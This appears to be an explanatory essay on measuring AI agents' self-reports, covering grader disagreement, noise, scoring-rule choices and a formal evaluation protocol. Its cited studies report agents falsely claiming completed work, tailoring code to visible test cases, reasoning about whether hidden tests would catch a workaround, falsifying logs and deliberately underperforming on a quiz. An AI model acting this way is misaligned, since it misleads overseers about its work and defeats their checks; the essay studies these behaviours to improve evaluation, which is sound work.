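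The stricter grader can also be the one that is wrong, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Pro, so it needs to be tested on known solutions like any other grader. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested each grader for a benchmark of 100 programming tasks on the reference solution, the unchanged program and a change that did nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also came with alternative solutions, lazy attempts and attempts to fool the grader. A team that runs the same test patches through its training-time and formal graders can see where the graders disagree before it runs any agent.

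### Good scores on familiar cases

Scores can also fall because the work fits only the cases that were checked repeatedly during development. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this drop can be, although it mainly measures finished software, not self-reports. The researchers gave coding agents 25 assignments to build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In 20 of the assignments, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases and receive scores and feedback. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen. For the other five assignments, they divided an existing benchmark into a visible part and an unseen part.

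| | Visible cases | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven newly built agents with the best visible scores | 90 or more | 9.9 on average |
| One extension of an existing agent, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average gain from improving an existing agent | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

The drop in the first two rows has two causes, one of which is a broader test. The visible cases covered only a small part of what the assignment asked for, and the unseen cases were designed to test other parts.

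The last row is a fairer comparison because both parts came from the same benchmark. Some of the difference arose because the rules kept whichever version had scored best on the visible part. But in 14 of the 25 improvement runs, the coding agents had also tailored their work to the visible cases. On the PinchBench benchmark, two DeepSeek models wrote instructions for the kinds of task they could see and used keywords to decide when to apply them. Their scores on the visible part rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, while their scores on the unseen part fell by about 15 points each.

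Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, files and feedback. Claims of completion conflicted with these records in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and in 3 of 19 reports on improvements. No report of partial failure conflicted with the records.

Six out of 42 is low considering how poorly the software worked. Of the 50 newly built agents in the main experiment, only three scored above 50 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 scored zero. The two results are compatible because they use different ground truths. A coding agent that writes "both example cases now pass" may be describing its records correctly, even if the software fails on everything else. A training-time check against the agent's own records would count that report as accurate, while a formal test of whether the software works might count it as false.

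### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

The way a tester asks for a self-report can also change how well it separates good work from bad. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied whether models judge an action more favourably when the conversation implies that it is their own. They had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct, in three formats:

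- In a new conversation, the user presented the patch and asked for a rating.
- In the original conversation, the user asked for a rating as a follow-up question.
- In a single response, the model wrote the patch and rated it.

The researchers ran the benchmark's tests to find out which patches worked. AUROC was 0.99 when models rated their own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 with a follow-up question, and 0.89 in a single response.

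The drop came mainly from faulty patches, which the models rated more highly in the conversation that had produced them. Their ratings of working patches rose less. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length didn't consistently reduce a similar bias in its ratings of harmful code.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings of harmful code usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the patch was already part of the model's side of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that made the patches look like Claude's own work.

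This could create a gap between training-time and formal results. During training, a team might collect several hundred patches once and have every checkpoint rate them, which avoids collecting new patches each time. If the agent instead rates patches it has just written in the formal test, the AUROC may be lower even if the model is identical. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who rely on fixed examples may overestimate how well a model can monitor itself and set the wrong threshold for approving its work.

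The size of the drop may not carry over to other settings. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found when models reviewed finished patches, so faults must be much easier to spot in one set of patches than in the other. Khullar and colleagues also used short exchanges, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in long runs with many steps.

### When a task looks like a test

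An agent might also report differently because it thinks it will be graded. A training-time check may use the same short prompts at every checkpoint while a formal test looks more like ordinary work, or the reverse may be true. Some tests tell the agent that it will be graded, as the one by Barkan and colleagues did.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how often models think about grading. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. They ran tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training before any safety training.

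On these tests, the share of responses where the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because the reasoning stayed about the same length in at least one test.

One test gives the agent an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. One response included reasoning about whether hidden tests would run after submission and whether they would catch the model's workaround. Reasoning of this kind appeared in 62.1% of responses from a late checkpoint and 58.3% of those from the released model.

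On two other tests, the same comparison gave opposite results.

| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

A team using only the first test would have expected the released model to behave much better than the checkpoint, while a team using only the second would have expected it to behave worse. The first result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or may have kept thinking about oversight without writing it down. Searching its reasoning for words such as "test" is therefore not enough to rule out that it was still thinking about oversight.

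More reasoning about grading doesn't always change behaviour either. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, such reasoning increased during training, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself and can accompany good or bad behaviour. But they also cite earlier experiments in which awareness of being tested changed how often o3 misbehaved.

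A reasonable objection to the concept of metagaming is that a conscientious worker also asks what will count as a good result. Prompts often don't say whether grading is part of the task, so the model has to guess, even if whoever wrote the prompt knows. A high rate of metagaming might therefore partly reflect unclear prompts. This objection matters less for someone trying to explain a gap in scores, who only needs to know whether the agent's reports change when the signs of grading change.

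A related hypothesis is that models have learned one way of working for tasks that look graded and another for ordinary requests. Much of their technical training uses tasks that end in a definite score. A prompt that resembles such a task might bring out habits that earned high scores, including shortcuts, while a conversation about how to design a program might not. Support so far comes largely from users who rarely see cheating in their daily work, although models cheat in some tests.

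Other users report shortcuts in everyday programming, so the contrast may be less sharp than the hypothesis suggests. Tasks that look graded also tend to be long and unsupervised, which might cause the same behaviour whatever the prompt looks like. Developers may also use other models to grade open-ended conversations during training, so ordinary requests may resemble graded tasks too. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same task with and without a visible score, and with and without a person checking in.

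OpenAI found metagaming in real use, but rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. The two rates come from different models, and reviewers saw only the cases that an automatic filter selected, so they could have missed some.

### When the model has changed

Further training can also change how a model reports, whereas the explanations so far could apply to a model that stayed the same. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on maths problems and rewarding it only for correct answers. Researchers tested the model throughout training on the same competition, AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Because the test stayed the same, the change must have come from the model.

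Further training can also improve an agent's reports. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), two methods that reward accurate confidence gave fairly weak estimates at step 40 and much better ones at step 80. A team with only the step-40 checkpoint might wrongly expect the finished model to report poorly. An agent's behaviour can also drift away from the labels it learned to report, as described earlier.

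### Testing both models under both protocols

The usual comparison is between a checkpoint's score in the training-time check and the finished model's score in the formal test. Both the model and the protocol (the tasks, grader and questions) differ, so a team can't tell which caused the gap. If it kept the checkpoint, it can separate the two effects by running both protocols on both models. The next table shows four hypothetical sets of results, all with the same gap between 75% and 50%.

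| Checkpoint, training-time protocol | Checkpoint, formal protocol | Final model, training-time protocol | Final model, formal protocol | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% | The protocol |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | The model |
| 75% | 62% | 63% | 50% | Both, separately |
| 75% | 74% | 74% | 50% | A combination of the two |

In the last row, the checkpoint does well under both protocols, but the final model does well only in the check its developers used during training. The model may have learned to handle the particular tasks or questions in that check, or to recognise the check. The developers may also have kept choosing versions that happened to do well on it.

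Let *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* be the four scores in the order of the columns. The average effects are

protocol effect = [(*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)] / 2

model effect = [(*A* − *C*) + (*B* − *D*)] / 2

and they always add up to the full gap, *A* − *D*. For the third row they are 13 and 12 points, and for the fourth they are 12.5 each. The averages are almost the same even though the causes are different, so a team should publish all four scores. It should also give the share of successful runs for each, because a final model that solves more tasks can have more accurate reports without any change in its reporting habits.

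Everything else should be the same in all four cells. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares published checkpoints using the same grader, dataset version and output limits, because differences in prompts and sampling can noticeably change a score. For agents, the surrounding software should also be the same. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 build the PDF translator with two different coding programs, and the translator scored 21.8 with one and 42.8 with the other.

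A team with several checkpoints should include more than one, since a single checkpoint may come from an unusually good or bad point in training.

### Changing one part of the protocol at a time

If the protocol causes much of the gap, the team can start from the training-time check and replace one part at a time with the formal version. The grader is the best part to replace first, because the team can apply the formal grader to saved runs without rerunning the agent. In the constructed example, changing the grader alone would lower measured accuracy from 75.5% to 39.5%. People should then read a sample of the 80 runs on which the graders disagree, since the formal grader could be the one that is wrong.

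Next, the team can go back to the end of each saved run and ask for the report in the formal evaluation's wording, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. The work is the same each time, so any consistent difference in the reports comes from the question or the conversation.

The tasks come last because they require new runs. To allow for a difference in difficulty, the team can take the rates at which the agent claims its successes (*h*) and admits its failures (*d*) on the new tasks, and work out what accuracy would be if 70% of runs succeeded, as in the original check:

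adjusted accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3*d*

For the harder tasks in the example, the adjustment gives 75.5% again, so difficulty explains the whole gap. If the adjusted figure stayed well below 75.5%, the agent would be reporting less accurately on the new tasks, not just failing more often. The adjustment doesn't work for a change of grader. With the stricter grader, it gives 71.2%, which removes most of a 36-point gap even though the agent and its work are the same.

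To test whether the agent responds to signs of grading, the team can give it the same tasks in two versions, one that mentions a score and one written like an ordinary request. If the agent discloses failures differently in the two versions, that would be good evidence that it does. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent might recognise both versions as tests.

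| What the team changes | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Grader, on saved runs | Accuracy falls | The graders disagree, and people need to check which is right |
| Question, on saved runs | Accuracy or AUROC falls | The wording or the conversation affects the report |
| Tasks | Accuracy falls, but *h* and *d* stay the same | The tasks are harder, and reporting habits haven't changed |
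| Tasks | *d* falls | The agent misses or hides more of its failures on the new tasks |
| Signs of grading | *d* changes | The agent reports differently when it expects a grade |

The effect of each change depends on the others, so the effects can't be added together. The stricter grader in the example rejects four out of seven successes, which lowers accuracy by 36 points on the original tasks. On the harder tasks it would lower accuracy by only about 15 points, because it would have fewer successes to reject. It therefore helps to repeat the steps in reverse, starting with the formal test and restoring one part of the training-time check at a time.

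*AgentSWE* includes an experiment of this kind. One might suspect that the newly built agents did badly on unseen cases because they ran out of time, since 15 of 270 runs had reached the limit. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent build all ten again with two and a half times as long for each case. None reached the new limit, but they still averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the unseen ones, so lack of time wasn't the main cause. (The new assignments also required each agent to use a language model in a way the researchers could trace, so time was not quite the only change.)

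Sometimes no single change reproduces the gap. Several small causes may have combined, or the first score may have come from a lucky batch of runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one *AgentSWE* assignment three times under the same conditions, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

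## How far one evaluation window can move, and how to limit it

A team that runs the same model, tasks and grader twice will usually get two different scores. In a small window, chance alone can move the score by ten points or more. The score moves more when the team repeats a few tasks many times. It also tends to rise when someone chooses among windows or scoring rules after seeing the results.

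### Fifty independent runs

Suppose that 80% of an agent's reports are right in the long run, and a team checks 50 runs, each on a different task. Count each report as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a true accuracy of *p*, the variance of one such result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 here. Averaging *N* independent results divides the variance by *N*, so the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and true accuracy) is

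standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*] = √(0.16 / 50) = 0.057

About 95% of windows fall within 11 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) of the true value, so the team could easily measure anything from 69% to 91%.

Comparing two windows is noisier still, because both scores vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, which gives a 95% range of about 16 points either way. If an agent scores 86% in one window of 50 runs and 72% in another, chance alone could explain the 14-point drop.

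Comparing two checkpoints on the same tasks helps, because neither gets a harder set. Suppose the first checkpoint alone reports correctly on nine of the 50 tasks, and the second alone on two. On the other 39, both are right or both are wrong. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6.5% of the time, so even a 14-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

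### Why repeating tasks adds less than it seems to

An agent can fail a task it has just solved, even with identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django, both at temperature zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable. The first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same, and then the wording diverged slightly. One run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

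Repeating tasks therefore gives some new information, but less than running new ones. Let *m* be the number of runs per task and *ρ* the correlation between results on the same task. The standard error becomes

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *N* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)]

If the 50 runs are ten tasks run five times each, and *ρ* is 0.5, the last factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The window then contains about as much information as 17 independent runs. The standard error rises to 0.098, and the 95% range widens to 19 points either way.

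A correlation of 0.5 between results on the same question is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. Those values would give ranges of 16 to 22 points for ten tasks repeated five times.

These correlations are for the correctness of answers, and those for the correctness of self-reports could differ. The two would be the same for an agent that always claims success, because its report is correct exactly when its answer is.

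The wider range applies if the team wants to know about tasks of this kind in general. If it cares only about those ten tasks, differences between tasks no longer add error, and the range shrinks to about 8 points. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3 (2026) and gives intervals for each. A published score with an interval of 8 points can therefore be correct but of little use for predicting results on next month's tasks.

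### Reporting the best of several windows

Now suppose the team runs ten independent windows of 50 runs and reports the best one. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score is

80% + 1.54 × 5.7 points ≈ 89%

(This uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives 88.3%.) The next window has an expected score of 80%, because the agent hasn't changed. This fall is called regression to the mean, and it can look just like a model getting worse between a training-time check and a formal test.

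Rerunning an evaluation until the result looks good has a similar effect. A single window has a 19% chance of reaching at least 86%, and a team willing to try ten windows has an 88% chance of getting at least one that does.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran real evaluations that can be compared with this calculation. They tested six combinations of model and agent software ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at each of two temperature settings. The scores measure how many tasks the agents solved, not how accurately they reported, but chance affects both in the same way. For Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym software, at the usual temperature, the ten scores averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best score was 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above the average, while the formula predicts 2.2. Across all twelve set-ups, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2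 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation for any of the six combinations.

Repeating the same tasks can also make the error look smaller than it is. All ten windows in that experiment used the same 500 tasks, so their standard deviation of 1.4 points reflects only differences between runs. A fresh sample of 500 tasks would add differences between tasks, bringing the standard error to about 1.9 points.

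Choosing the best checkpoint during training is still reasonable, because some checkpoints really are better, but its winning score can be far too high. Suppose the true accuracies of ten checkpoints average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each checkpoint gets a window of 50 independent runs. Only 22% of the variation in the measured scores comes from real differences:

3² / (3² + 5.7²) = 0.22

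The best measured score will average about 90%, 10 points above the mean. The winner's true accuracy will be only about 82%, because 22% of that 10-point lead reflects a real difference in accuracy. The team can correct for this by running the winner on just 50 new tasks and reporting only that score.

### Scoring rules chosen after the results

A score can also change without any reruns. In another constructed window of 50 runs, the agent files 45 reports, 36 of which are right, and five reports are missing. The team then applies a series of rules that each sound sensible.

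| Rule | Right reports | Reports counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing reports as wrong | 36 | 50 | 72% |
| Drop missing reports | 36 | 45 | 80% |
| Also exclude four runs that timed out | 35 | 41 | 85% |
| Also raise the threshold for a claim of success | 37 | 41 | 90% |

In the third row, the agent had reported wrongly on three of the four excluded runs. In the last row, the agent reports probabilities, and the team raises the threshold for counting a report as a claim of success from 50% to 80%. That turns three false claims of success into correct reports of failure, and one true claim of success into an incorrect report of failure.

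The score has risen by 18 points without anyone inventing data. Missing reports can matter in large evaluations too, as they did in *AutoformBench*. Excluding failed runs also raises the share of successes among the remaining runs, which makes a blanket claim of success look more accurate.

According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instability at the companies that provide access to models are the biggest source of evaluation errors. A run that ended because the provider's service went down reveals little about the agent, so there can be good reason to exclude it. But an agent can also time out because it is stuck, and users will run into that failure too. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore counted timeouts and other unrecoverable errors as wrong answers.

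A good exclusion rule doesn't depend on what the agent reported. Blandfort and Pawar left out 15 of their 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the measured behaviour was constant or too noisy to rank. Their rule used only the behaviour, so it couldn't favour one way of predicting it over another.

Choosing the question's wording after seeing the scores inflates accuracy in the same way as choosing the best window. If three wordings each have a true accuracy of 80% and each gets its own window of 50 runs, the highest score will be about 85% on average. Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect on the smaller models' direct self-reports, using two versions of the question, one with a request to answer honestly and one without. Picking the better-scoring version for each model and evaluation raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, and by 0.28 in one case. The average correlation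 for direct self-reports in their main test was only 0.04.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists many more such choices, including the model version, the time limit, the handling of refusals and the number of retries. To show how much they can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand shifts an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

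Some of the spread in this demonstration may reflect real differences between models, and between questions, in how prone they are to anchoring. Only the rule for outliers is purely a choice about analysis, so treating all of the spread as arbitrary would overstate the problem of flexible analysis. But a researcher who reported three models that agreed, without mentioning the other six, would still mislead readers.

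Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Some economists see little point in this when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration matters more for cheap experiments because they make it easier to search for a pleasing result. Long agent runs cost more, but the same argument applies because rescoring saved runs costs almost nothing, as the table above shows.

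A team could also try several versions first and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though this depends on their honesty. Testing on new tasks protects better against a lucky choice, because the luck won't carry over, but it doesn't protect against a biased rule. For example, if an agent doesn't report when it fails, dropping the missing reports will raise its score on every set of tasks.

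### What survived a frozen test

Blandfort and Pawar's held-out test shows how well promising results hold up on new data. They wrote down thirteen expectations before scoring it. The next table compares development and test results for the eight evaluations that had both. It leaves out the blackmail evaluation, so some test figures differ slightly from the averages given earlier. The self-advantage is how much better a model's answers fit its own behaviour than other models' behaviour.

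| Correlation, or difference in correlation | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advantage, using a forbidden tool (PropensityBench) | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Self-advantage, exam questions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Gain from basing invented scenarios on the real test items | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Self-prediction when shown the exact items | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Self-prediction by comparing two situations | 0.16 | 0.22 |
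| Prediction from other models' average behaviour | 0.61 | 0.55 |

A team that stopped after development could have reported that models showed self-knowledge on two evaluations, and could have recommended a compute-heavy sampling method that seemed to improve greatly with access to the real items. Neither result replicated on the test. The broader averages in the last three rows changed by at most 0.06.

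Selection probably explains part of the difference. The two evaluations drew attention because their self-advantage stood out among the eight, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be higher than the true value. The averages combine many models and evaluations, and nobody chose them for being large.

Correlations also vary more by chance when they come from fewer situations. On the test, each model's correlation came from ten situations on PropensityBench and 23 subjects on the exam questions. If predictions and behaviour were unrelated, a correlation from ten situations would fall between −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of cases, and one from 23 subjects would fall between −0.41 and 0.41. Averaging over models narrows these ranges, but less than averaging independent results would, because the models face the same situations and often give similar answers. Blandfort and Pawar note that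 the results based on the fewest situations moved the most.

Chance may not be the only cause on PropensityBench. Blandfort and Pawar deliberately put all of its cyber-security scenarios into the test part, so the models also faced a new kind of task. They might have a small self-advantage in the other areas but not in cyber-security. This is less of a problem for the exam questions, since both parts contain ordinary exam subjects.

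Nine of the thirteen expectations held, one held partly and three failed. This is a reasonable record, but some of the expectations were easy to meet. One was that the correlation for direct self-reports would be at most 0.17, and it was 0.03. The three failures are more informative, because two of them would probably have appeared as findings without a frozen test.

### What benchmark papers disclose

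Readers can account for selection and flexible rules only if they know what a team did. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differ by about ten points. The evaluations used different agent software, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

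They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks of single questions or short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described five things: the benchmark version, the software around the model, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure.

| | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
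| Software around the model | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens, how much time or how much money it took to run the models. None identified the exact software environment either. Some gave a version label, but the label's owner can later attach it to different software.

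The types of failure matter most for self-reports because they show how many runs timed out or ended without a usable answer. Only one agent paper, on AgentBench, gave full counts. Three gave partial information and four gave none.

The extra category for agent software slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once. It covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not later reports of results on them. The original SWE-bench paper scored zero for agent software partly because it tested models without an agent. The scores therefore show which details are easy to leave out, but not how well developers document formal evaluations today.

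### A protocol for a formal evaluation

A team can limit most of these problems by making its decisions in this order. The figures assume a true accuracy of about 80%.

1. **Fix what will be tested and how.** Write down the exact model version, the agent software, the wording of each question, the grader, the exclusion rules and one main score. State what counts as a missing report, and when a service failure allows a rerun. Record how many prompts and checkpoints the team tried beforehand. This takes little computing but a good deal of staff time, mostly for checking the grader on known solutions. The team also gives up the freedom to switch to a better analysis later, although it can publish one if it labels it as an addition.

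2. **Set the number of tasks.** With one run per task, a 95% range of 10 points either way takes about 62 tasks, 5 points takes 246, and 3 points takes 683. If the team has too few tasks, it can repeat them, but at a price. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, a range of 5 points takes 148 tasks and 740 runs. Comparisons need more. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between two models takes about 1,000 independent runs of each. The failure disclosure rate needs its own calculation, because only failed runs count. If 30% of 246 runs fail and the agent discloses about 30% of those failures, the range for that rate is about 10 points either way.

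3. **Hide the test set.** The people who choose prompts and checkpoints shouldn't see the test tasks or any scores on them, and the tasks shouldn't enter the training data. NIST has started a programme of this kind, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, which keeps test data away from models in advance. The main cost is tasks that the team can't use for development. Blandfort and Pawar set aside 23 of their 57 exam subjects. Somebody also has to write new tasks once the results have influenced further work on the model.

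4. **Run the test once.** The team should keep the result even if it is disappointing, and rerun individual tasks only under the rule it wrote down. The price depends heavily on the work. The programming runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used about 426,000 tokens each, so 246 of them would use about 105 million. At the limit of $200 per run in *AutoformBench*, 246 proofs could cost up to $49,200. For behavioural self-predictions, asking the questions is cheap, and nearly all the money goes on measuring the behaviour.

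5. **Report intervals by task, and every missing report.** Average the results for each task first, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives the standard error without having to estimate the correlation separately. With only ten tasks, the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the range in the earlier example from 19 to 22 points. If every report is right, this formula gives a range of zero, which is too optimistic. After 50 correct reports out of 50, the true error rate could still be about 6%. For missing reports, the team should give the accuracy if all were wrong and if all were right, which in the constructed window is 72% and 82%. This step costs a few hours of analysis and perhaps a less impressive headline. Publishing the results for each task also lets readers see whether one task dominates. *Engineering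 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lead of 0.054 between two set-ups in a single run, in which one task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

6. **Repeat the test on a second window.** The second window should have new tasks of the same kind, because repeating the old ones would leave any error from the choice of tasks in place. It doubles the cost of running the agent and writing tasks. With 246 tasks in each window, chance alone could make the two scores differ by about 7 points, so a larger gap would be a reason to look for a change in the model, the grader or the tasks. If the scores agree within that margin, the team should publish both along with their average, which has a range of about 3.5 points either way.
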